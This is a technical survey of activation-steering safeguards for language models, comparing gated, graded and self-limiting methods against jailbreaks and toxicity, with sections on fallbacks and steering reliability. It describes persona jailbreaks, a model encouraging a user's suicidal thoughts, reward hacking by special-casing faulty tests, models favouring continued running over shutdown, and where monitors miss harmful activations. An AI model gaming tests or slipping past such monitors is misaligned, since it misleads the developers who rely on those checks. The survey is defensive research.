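| Model | Harmful: original / always on / SafeSwitch | Safe but alarming: original / always on / SafeSwitch |
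|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 / 2.3 / 6.6 | 73.5 / 36.5 / 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.6 / 2.8 / 11.1 | 70.5 / 40.5 / 61.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8 / 2.0 / 9.0 | 74.0 / 30.0 / 54.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9 / 0.8 / 7.6 | 79.0 / 2.0 / 55.5 |

On ordinary trivia questions, SafeSwitch left three models' scores unchanged and lowered the fourth's by 0.05 points, while the permanent refusal head cut Ministral's score from 58.4 to 25.1. This is the clearest evidence in the early work that a closed gate has little or no effect on performance. The gate was much less reliable on safe requests that sounded harmful, where SafeSwitch lowered scores by 9 to 23.5 points. Its false alarms included questions about historical events and violent games. It tended to miss harmful requests that were hidden among harmless ones or were about subjects it didn't classify as sensitive, such as promoting a religion.

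The refusal head was also trained on requests from the two safety benchmarks used to test it. When Han and colleagues trained Llama's refusal head on only one of them, TrustLLM, the model answered 29.6% of the requests in the other, Sorry-Bench, compared with 6.6% when the head was trained on both. The higher figure is probably a better guide to how SafeSwitch would handle unfamiliar requests, and it is still about half the original model's rate.

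### DSAS and graded steering

CAST and SafeSwitch are switches, so a score just above the threshold has the same effect as a very high one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, let the monitor's score set the strength. Their method, DSAS, attaches a logistic probe to each steered layer. For every token, the probe gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the steered activation is

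h′ = (1 − g) × h + g × T(h)

where T is any steering method. If T adds a vector, this becomes h′ = h + gαv. For example, with v = (3, 0) and α = 1, a harmless activation at (0, 1) with g = 0.05 moves only to (0.15, 1), while a harmful one at (0.5, 2) with g = 0.9 moves to (3.2, 2).

The probes need little data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained them on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which tokens made a sentence toxic. If a probe can't distinguish toxic sentences from neutral ones, its output stays near 0.5 and DSAS steers everything at about half strength, whereas a switch that never fires provides no protection.

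Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the methods under the same limits on harm to the model's abilities. They increased each method's strength as far as they could without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, by more than 3%. The table shows the remaining toxicity as a percentage.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
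|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.5 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Always-on vector | 4.5 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 14.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| The same vector with DSAS | 3.5 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

On both Qwen models, each kind of gate beat always-on steering. On Gemma 2, however, CAST left three times as much toxicity as always-on steering did, probably because the gate stayed closed on much of the text that needed steering. Side effects of steering are a less likely explanation, since CAST barely changed Gemma's perplexity or exam score. If a monitor misses enough of the text that needs steering, a developer is better off steering all the time.

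### GAPS and steering only some dimensions

CAST and DSAS use a gate to control when to steer, but once it opens, they add the whole vector. *GAPS*, from September 2026, also selects which of the thousands of numbers in the activation to change. Some of these numbers carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, and others may already have acceptable values, so changing them would disturb the model for no benefit.

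GAPS calculates in advance how well each number separates examples of unwanted text from examples of wanted text, using the AUROC. With n₁ and n₂ examples of the two kinds, a number with no information would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

GAPS keeps a number only if its AUROC is more than seven of these standard deviations (σ₀) from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the AUROC must be below 0.39 or above 0.61.

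While the model writes, a second test checks the current value of each number. GAPS models each number's values in wanted and unwanted text as two bell curves, and steers the number only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. Suppose a number averages 0 in wanted text and 2 in unwanted text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. GAPS steers it only when its value is above 1.

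This test treats wanted and unwanted text as equally common. If unwanted text made up only 1% of cases, the boundary in this example would move from 1 to about 3.3. The paper suggests this kind of adjustment for developers who expect mostly harmless text, but reports no results for it.

The full rule multiplies everything together. If g is the output of CAST's or DSAS's gate, and mᵢ is 1 when number i passes both tests and 0 otherwise, then

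h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α × g × mᵢ × vᵢ

*GAPS* uses the same limits on perplexity and exam performance as the DSAS comparison. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, and how often a banned concept such as "football" still appeared, relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen 3 1.7B | Concept, Gemma 3 4B | Concept, Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
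| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

GAPS improved on the gate alone in all eight comparisons. Most of the gain came from the test of current values. With DSAS on Gemma 3, that test alone reduced toxicity to 1.26%. However, both models are small, and neither task involved refusing dangerous requests. The paper also reports each method's results at the best of many steering strengths, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would at a strength chosen in advance.

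Without GAPS, CAST and DSAS performed about equally well in these results, although DSAS had been far better on Gemma 2. One possible reason is that *GAPS* runs CAST's check at every generated token instead of once per prompt.

### Three separate design choices

These methods differ in what the monitor reads, how often it decides and whether the response is graded. Published comparisons usually change several of these at once, so they can't show which one caused the difference in results. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses another combination, with one decision per prompt and a graded response.

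| Method | What the monitor reads | When it decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | the prompt, at a chosen layer | once per prompt | on or off |
| SafeSwitch | the prompt and three tokens of the reply | once per reply | on or off |
| AdaSteer | the prompt, along two directions | once per prompt | graded, with no off state |
| DSAS | the current token, at each steered layer | every token | graded |
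| GAPS | each number in the current activation | every generated token | on or off for each number, scaled by CAST's or DSAS's gate |

A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but it can't respond if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply. Reading the reply solves this, but part of the reply gets through before the monitor can act.

A monitor that checks every token has more chances to catch harm but also to raise false alarms. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1% per token and its errors were independent, it would fire at least once in 39% of harmless 500-token replies. This matters little if each alarm affects only one token, but a great deal if the first alarm changes the rest of the reply, so checking every token is better suited to brief interventions.

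Graded steering makes errors near the threshold less harmful. But a logistic probe's output is never exactly zero, so DSAS slightly steers every harmless token and loses the advantage of leaving the model unchanged on harmless text.

A switch can also steer no more strongly than necessary. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about whether a running process should accept being shut down. When the monitor fires and the model's answer favors continuing to run, the system tries five steering strengths, starting with the weakest, and uses the first that changes the answer. If none does, it leaves the model unsteered. The monitor caught 72 of 96 shutdown scenarios and raised eight false alarms, none of which changed an answer. However, this good detection was of little use because steering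 changed the model's answer in only two scenarios, and in each only when the options appeared in one particular order.

AdaSteer has no gate at all. It adds two vectors to every input, one that promotes refusal and one that promotes compliance:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

The strengths λᵣ and λ꜀ depend on where the prompt's activation lies along two directions. The first separates harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. The second separates harmless requests from harmful ones among those the model answered. To set λᵣ, Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly they had to steer the model before it refused each harmful request it had answered, and fitted a straight line to the results. They set λ꜀ in the same way, using harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

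Zhao and colleagues tested CAST and AdaSteer on seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Qwen 2.5 7B resisted 41% of the attacks with neither method, 42% with CAST and 92% with AdaSteer. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 30%, 34% and 86%. They attribute CAST's poor results to its condition, which separates openly harmful prompts from harmless ones, because jailbreaks resemble the harmless ones. The comparison doesn't show that graded steering is better in itself, since AdaSteer also reads different directions from CAST, and they tuned it on a small separate set of jailbreaks.

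AdaSteer has no gate, so it steers harmless requests too and relies on a push toward compliance to offset the push toward refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary requests received average pushes of 0.09 toward refusal and 0.22 toward compliance, while one type of jailbreak received 0.22 and 0.03. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance vector, the model answered only 74% of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 98%. A closed gate would have left harmless requests unsteered.

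## The case for a correction that is always present and limits itself

Like AdaSteer, a self-limiting correction has no separate gate to turn it on, but it shrinks to zero or nearly zero when an activation already looks safe. If it does this reliably, a developer can leave it running on every token.

A self-limiting correction is attractive mainly because its mistakes should do less harm. If it slightly misjudges an activation, it can make a slight change, whereas a gate that misjudges a harmless request applies the full steering vector. The correction can also respond to problems that don't begin with the user's request, because it acts on the activation at every token, while CAST checks only the prompt.

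Such a correction adds almost no generation time. On Llama 3.3 70B, Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering, and 60.8 and 61.3 with their two self-limiting methods.

### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) designed a correction that keeps a model in its usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a jester, a ghost and a lawyer, and recorded the average activation for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the model's average activation when it behaved normally. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, that points from other characters towards the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

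Models can drift along this axis without an attack. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away from it. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation with their correction applied, the model recognized the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

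The correction, activation capping, sets a limit on how far an activation can move from the assistant end. Let v be the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. Then v · h is the activation's position along the axis, and with a threshold τ (tau) the rule is

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. For example, if v is (1, 0) and τ is 2, an activation of (3, 1) stays where it is. An activation of (1.5, 1) moves by 0.5 to (2, 1), and one of (−1, 1) moves by 3 to the same point. The second coordinate never changes. The result is the closest activation to the original that satisfies v · h ≥ τ, so capping works like a safety filter in a control system with that constraint.

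To choose the threshold τ, Lu and colleagues measured positions along the axis in 912,000 replies, some in the model's normal character and some in other roles. They tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. It was close to the average position of normal replies. If normal replies are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below τ, so this cap makes many small changes in ordinary use.

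Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each combining an instruction to play a harmful character with a question that invites a harmful answer. Without steering, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without the character succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss, and some scores rose slightly, on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence).

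A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so results on a new test would probably be somewhat worse. They did not test any reasoning models or any of the most capable models at the time.

The axis also measures character, which is only loosely related to harm. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping therefore suits attacks that work by changing the model's character, and would do little to prevent a harmful answer given in the assistant's normal character.

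### Target projection and mirror projection

Herbster and colleagues wanted to correct a model whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it to be dishonest or dismissive. They trained a logistic regression classifier to separate good replies from bad ones, and took both the steering direction v and the threshold m from it. Both of their methods leave an activation alone when its position along v, written ρ (rho), is at or above m. The methods differ in what they do when ρ is below m.

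Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every activation below the threshold to the same position s, well inside the good region:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves it by an amount proportional to its distance from the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With m = 0 and s = 3, target projection moves activations of −0.1 and −2 both to 3. With α = 1, mirror projection reflects them across the threshold, to 0.1 and 2. The researchers used an α of 3 or 4, and at 4, mirror projection moves −2 to 14.

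They compared both methods with always-on steering on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion.

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Malicious system prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Always-on steering | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
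| Target projection | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. The self-limiting methods were not consistently better at this, and on Qwen always-on steering restored far more honesty than either of them. They should be better at preserving the model's other abilities, which the researchers tested with MMLU and other benchmarks. Llama normally scored 82.2 on MMLU. With compassion steering, its score fell by about 7 points under always-on steering, 4 under target projection and hardly at all under mirror projection.

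Honesty steering gave a different result. Mirror projection lowered the score by about 3 points, and always-on steering, which changes every activation, lowered it by about 13. Target projection lowered it by 16, to 65.8, even though it is designed to leave safe activations alone.

The cause was the position of the threshold. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest replies about the model's own failures. Exam questions are neither, so training didn't determine which side of the threshold they would fall on. On Llama, many of their tokens fell below or near it, so target projection moved them to s as if they were dishonest. Target projection didn't cause this loss on Qwen.

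Herbster and colleagues also set the target, s, very far away in the honesty experiments, at 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. This is less extreme than it sounds, because they calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. Mirror projection used the same threshold but moved tokens near it only a little, which would explain why it did less damage, though it also restored less honesty.

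The same honesty direction also reduced dishonesty from other sources. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave in unrelated areas and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56% to 46%. With a direction taken from the model before fine-tuning, target projection raised the score to 79% and mirror projection raised it to 75%. This supports the claim that a correction can work without identifying the source of a problem. But always-on steering also raised the original model's MASK score, from 54% to 77%, so the gains may come more from the direction than from the self-limiting rule.

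The corrections also had to act on the prompt. When target projection was applied only to the reply's tokens, Llama's honesty score was 42 instead of 77. Much of the benefit apparently comes from weakening the malicious instructions as the model processes them, before there is any reply to monitor.

### AlphaSteer and the space that harmless prompts don't use

One way to avoid the failure on Llama is to use harmless prompts when calculating the correction. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *AlphaSteer*. They collected activations from many harmless prompts and found their null space, the set of directions along which none of those activations has any component. A correction that depends only on an activation's component in the null space can't affect the prompts used to find that space.

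The steered activation is

h′ = h + λMPh

The matrix P discards everything outside the null space. A second matrix, M, turns what remains into the refusal vector when the prompt is harmful, and λ (lambda) sets the strength. Sheng and colleagues fitted M to examples of harmful prompts by least squares, with a penalty on large values.

Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 0) and (5, 0). The second number is zero in both, so P keeps only the second number. If a harmful prompt has activation (3, 2), P reduces it to (0, 2). If the refusal vector is (4, 2), M has to turn (0, 2) into (4, 2). With λ = 1, the harmful activation then moves to (7, 4), and the harmless ones stay where they are. A new harmless prompt with activation (5, 0.1) gets 5% of the refusal vector, and a borderline prompt with activation (3, 1) gets half.

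AlphaSteer has no threshold, because the push grows in proportion to the activation's component in the null space. An activation at (3, −2) would therefore get the refusal vector in reverse, which would make refusal less likely. Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, and Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none, so the push on harmless prompts is small but not zero.

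The evaluation tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. It measured usefulness as the average score on two mathematics tests, a test of general instructions and a set of safe questions that sound harmful. Each table cell gives the results without steering, with always-on steering, with CAST and with AlphaSteer.

| Model | Attacks resisted (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 / 100 / 80.6 / 91.9 | 67.1 / 29.1 / 30.2 / 67.3 |
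| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6 / 100 / 67.3 / 97.3 | 77.6 / 19.7 / 30.1 / 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 / 99.4 / 73.0 / 98.2 | 63.8 / 2.4 / 25.3 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of always-on steering with almost no loss of usefulness. In the same comparison, CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its condition misclassified mathematics problems as malicious prompts.

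That is a danger with a gate, but a developer would notice if a model failed every mathematics problem and would adjust the threshold. CAST's results also vary greatly between research teams. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it did little better than no steering on the same Qwen and Gemma models. AlphaSteer's advantage over a carefully tuned gate is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

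Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with DSAS, their own graded gate, and found that DSAS gave a better trade-off on all three models they tested. AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen 2.5 7B, although that is one of its best models in the table above. They also say DSAS is easier to inspect because its gate shows which tokens caused the steering. Neither team's comparison is neutral. Sheng and colleagues also did not establish whether AlphaSteer works on reasoning models.

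### BarrierSteer

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier functions from control engineering, which are positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. Nobody can write down such a function for language, so Tran and colleagues trained small neural networks to compute one from the model's activations. They labelled every token of a harmful reply as unsafe, because their data didn't show which tokens made the reply harmful.

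Their method, BarrierSteer, leaves an activation alone if all the barrier values are at least zero. Otherwise, it looks at how the activation has changed since the previous token and finds the closest change that satisfies

(rate of change of b) + αb ≥ 0

where b is the barrier value and α sets the strength. Suppose an activation is a single number and b is equal to it, with α = 0.01. If the activation was 3 at the previous token and is −0.1 now, the condition requires a change of at least 0.001, whereas the actual change was −3.1. BarrierSteer therefore sets the activation to 3.001, roughly where it was one token earlier. If it had risen from −2 to −1, the change would already satisfy the condition, and BarrierSteer would leave it at −1 even though this is still unsafe.

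The researchers tested nine kinds of attack, using harmful subjects that were not in the training data. Each cell gives the percentage or score before and after adding BarrierSteer.

| Model | Successful attacks | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 / 0.0 | 28.0 / 32.0 | 71.9 / 71.9 | 74.2 / 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 / 0.8 | 20.4 / 21.0 | 64.7 / 63.1 | 64.2 / 62.6 |
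| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 1.3 | 41.6 / 43.4 | 46.5 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 20.9 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 23.9 / 0.7 | 27.6 / 29.4 | 55.7 / 55.7 | 24.9 / 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of these attacks with few side effects, though it halved Qwen's mathematics score. However, the training data included the same nine kinds of attack, and a tenth kind that adapts to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma.

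The correction limits itself only if its strength, α, is low. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals of safe prompts from 29% to 77% and cut the MMLU score from 55.7 to 37.8. At any strength, BarrierSteer leaves activations unchanged if its barriers classify them as harmless, so the barriers must misclassify many harmless activations. A low α keeps the effects of those errors small.

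Tran and colleagues also tested whether BarrierSteer's success came from its correction or its detection. On Gemma, they used the same learned barrier only to switch on a fixed intervention, either adding a steering vector or removing a direction from the activation. Attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with the first intervention and 12.5% with the second, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer's adaptive correction with the same detector.

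But the two fixed interventions were weak even when left on all the time, allowing 19.0% and 13.6% of attacks. Adding the switch slightly improved both. The experiment shows that a good detector can't make up for a poor steering vector. A switch with a stronger vector might have come much closer to BarrierSteer.

The mathematical guarantee applies only to the learned barriers. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an activation that a barrier classifies as safe can still lead to harmful text, because later layers continue to process it, and they make no worst-case claim about what the model writes.

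### Addition, caps and floors against reward hacking

The comparisons so far mostly involve short exchanges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) tests longer work. It studies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Meek, Cox and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing special answers for the faulty cases. An honest model would submit a correct program and let it fail the tests.

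They compared three ways to change an activation's position p along a direction:

addition: p′ = p + s

cap: p′ = the smaller of p and τ

floor: p′ = the larger of p and τ

They applied these rules to three directions. The first separates reasoning that leads to hacking from reasoning that rejects it. The second is an optimized vector, trained directly to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. The third points towards reasoning that cites a written set of rules against hacking. The table shows results for some of the settings of each direction, as percentages of 60 runs. The last column shows how often the model solved the original problems, whose tests were correct.

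| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Written rules in the prompt, no steering | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Hacking direction, addition of −4 | 2 | 88 | 70 |
| Optimized vector, cap at −12 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
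| Optimized vector, addition of 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Rules direction, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Rules direction, addition of 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |

Caps along the hacking direction reduced hacking from 27% to between 0% and 10%, with little change in the number of problems solved. But simple addition did just as well, and adding the optimized vector worked best. With only 60 runs per setting, the 90% confidence interval around a solve rate of 75% is 65% to 83%, so most of the differences in the last column could be chance. Still, the experiment gives no sign that a self-limiting rule was necessary, since always-on steering stopped the hacking without harming the model's programming ability.

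Meek and colleagues nevertheless give three reasons to prefer caps in principle. Small changes are less likely to push a model into a state unlike any it has learned to handle. Changing fewer tokens leaves fewer chances for side effects. A cap also limits the range of activations that the model can reach, so a developer has fewer possibilities to check.

Floors did worse than caps, probably because the floors were too low. Meek and colleagues tried them only along the rules direction, and addition worked well along that direction. The result doesn't show that a floor is a worse rule, since a floor along one direction is the same operation as a cap along the opposite direction. In these terms, Lu and colleagues' activation capping is a floor.

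### How far this differs from a switch

A cap still contains a monitor, because it calculates v · h and compares it with τ, just as a linear probe compares its score with a threshold. Lu and colleagues describe activation capping as "a form of conditional steering". If a dangerous activation scores as safe, a cap does nothing, just like a closed gate. A developer also has to choose the threshold and check it on new kinds of input. Meek and colleagues had to set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings when they moved from programming to ordinary questions, because the activations covered a different range.

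The main difference is what happens after the comparison. The table shows where each rule moves an activation along the steering direction when the threshold is 0. Always-on steering and the switch both add 3, target projection uses a target of 3, and mirror projection uses α = 1.

| Rule | From 1 | From 0.1 | From −0.1 | From −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | 4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | −1 |
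| Switch | 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | −1 |
| Target projection | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mirror projection | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Cap | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Caps and mirror projection change smoothly at the threshold. An activation just below it moves very little, so a small error in the score causes only a small error in the correction. The switch and target projection jump at the threshold, leaving an activation at 0.1 unchanged but moving a nearly identical one at −0.1 by about 3. Such jumps could also cause chattering. Target projection limits itself only in the sense that it is sometimes off.

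BarrierSteer can jump too, because it skips activations with a positive barrier value. In the earlier example, it would leave 0.1 where it was but move −0.1 to 3.001. AlphaSteer has no threshold, so it doesn't jump, but it shares DSAS's drawback of rarely leaving harmless activations exactly unchanged.

All the rules that test a threshold, including the switch, have an advantage over always-on steering as long as harmless text stays on the safe side of the threshold. The smooth rules also limit the damage when harmless text crosses it. Suppose the positions of harmless tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the same settings as before, the average distance each rule moves a harmless token is as follows.

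| Rule | Curve centred on 2 (safe side) | Curve centred on −1 (wrong side) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Switch | 0.07 | 2.52 |
| Target projection | 0.08 | 3.61 |
| Mirror projection | 0.02 | 2.17 |
| Cap | 0.01 | 1.08 |

When the threshold is in the wrong place, target projection moves harmless tokens further than always-on steering does. The MMLU results on Llama follow the same order, with target projection doing the most damage, always-on steering slightly less and mirror projection the least. A smooth rule still needs a moderate slope, because mirror projection with α = 4 would move these tokens four times as far.

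The cap's corrections may also be too small to prevent unsafe behaviour, because the cap moves an unsafe activation only as far as the threshold. A developer can raise the threshold, but the cap then changes more harmless tokens, and a high enough threshold would affect every token.

A correction that checks every token also lacks one of the main benefits of a gate like CAST, which leaves most harmless replies unchanged. If a cap changed 1% of harmless tokens, each independently, only 0.7% of harmless 500-token replies would be unchanged. Most of the changes might be too small to matter, but the developer would have to test the capped model to find out.

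Finally, a cap can correct an activation without anyone learning that something went wrong. A developer could record every large correction and send the worst cases to a person, but would then need a second threshold to decide which cases to send.

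## The case for stopping or handing over instead of steering

With both conditional steering and self-limiting corrections, the original model still writes the reply, but with altered activations. The third view is that once a monitor has fired, a system should stop relying on that model and refuse, halt, or hand over to a second classifier, another model or a person. These fallbacks are attractive mainly because a developer can work out in advance what they will do, though they won't always give better answers than a steered model would.

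### The argument from robotics

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that systems built on foundation models, such as large language models, typically lack certified operating regions and a verified fallback with a precise rule for switching to it, both of which runtime assurance depends on in robots. A certified operating region is a set of conditions in which engineers have shown that they can keep the system safe.

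An alarm suggests that the model is operating outside the conditions in which its developer trusts it. Steering keeps the same network running in the same conversation and adds a disturbance, and the developer has probably tested the steered model less than the unsteered one. A fallback whose behaviour depends less on the conversation would be safer. A fixed refusal does not depend on it at all, since its text is the same whatever the user wrote.

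| Fallback | What the developer can know in advance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | the exact reply | the user needed an answer |
| Halt | the model will take no further actions | the task is at a point where stopping does harm |
| Second classifier | its error rates on test cases | it misses the same cases as the first |
| Another model | its results in its own tests | it takes over a long or manipulated conversation |
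| Person | who decides, and what they may approve | delay, overload or a mistake |
| Steered model | average effects on test prompts | the vector has no effect, or the opposite one, on this input |

In Ramnauth and colleagues' own system, a second model checks each proposed reply against written constraints, then blocks it, requests a new one or redirects the conversation. They have used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They don't claim to have a verified fallback for language, and they acknowledge that the system offers no absolute guarantees, because social norms are hard to specify and it can't be certain of a person's state. Robotics therefore gives a good reason to separate the fallback from the model, but it doesn't prove that any particular fallback is safe.

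### Replacing a refusal vector with a fixed refusal

If the aim of steering is to make the model refuse, the gate could simply send a refusal itself. The results that Lee and colleagues published for CAST allow a rough estimate of the difference. On Danube 3 4B, the refusal vector produced refusals to only 77% of harmful prompts even when it was always on. The published rates imply that CAST's gate fired on about 76% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones. The unsteered model refused 46.2% and 0.6%, so with a fixed refusal at the same gate, the totals would be

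harmful prompts refused: 0.76 × 100% + 0.24 × 46.2% ≈ 87%

harmless prompts refused: 0.026 × 100% + 0.974 × 0.6% ≈ 3.2%

CAST actually achieved 69.8% protection with 1.8% over-refusal. The fixed refusal would add 17 points to protection and 1.4 points to over-refusal. On Hermes 2 Pro, where the vector nearly always worked, protection would rise only from 83% to about 85%. These estimates assume that the prompts that opened the gate were typical in other respects.

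A refusal vector therefore needs some other advantage over a fixed message. It might produce a more helpful refusal, or let the model answer some of the harmless requests that set off false alarms.

### Anthropic's switch to a visible handover

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic originally planned to handle requests about developing frontier language models without switching models or telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original documentation, which said that Fable would be made less effective through methods such as changed prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning.

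Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible handover to Opus. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff".

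The episode is weak evidence against steering itself, because the complaints were about secrecy and a steered reply can also carry a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company took as signs of distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs. Anthropic does not identify which method caused the failures.

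The handover also makes it easier to estimate what a flagged user can obtain. Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers sent that work to Opus. As long as the classifiers flag the request, Anthropic can rely on tests of Opus, a model it already knows. A steered model would need new tests for each steering vector and strength.

### How reliably steering works on individual inputs

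A verified backup has a guarantee that covers every state in a known set. Evidence that steering works on average is much weaker. Suppose a vector raises a behaviour score by 3 on six inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other four. The average effect is (6 × 3 − 4 × 2)/10 = +1, even though steering made behaviour worse on four of the ten inputs.

Such reversals are common. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors made with seven types of prompt. All seven types had the desired effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Vectors were more effective when the differences between the paired training examples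 pointed in similar directions, so a developer can screen out some bad vectors in advance.

A fallback has to work when the model is behaving badly, which may be when steering is least dependable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which vectors generalized best when the model already showed the desired behaviour without steering. The vectors had smaller effects when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the most common type of failure occurred when the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the setting.

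Measuring the activation again after steering may not reveal a failure. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested steering under stress, including with disguised prompts. In some cases, the activations still moved in the intended direction but the model's behaviour no longer changed with them, while in others steering still worked well.

A model can also recover from steering partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their assigned task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. This tendency could protect a model from hostile steering, but it could also undo a safety intervention.

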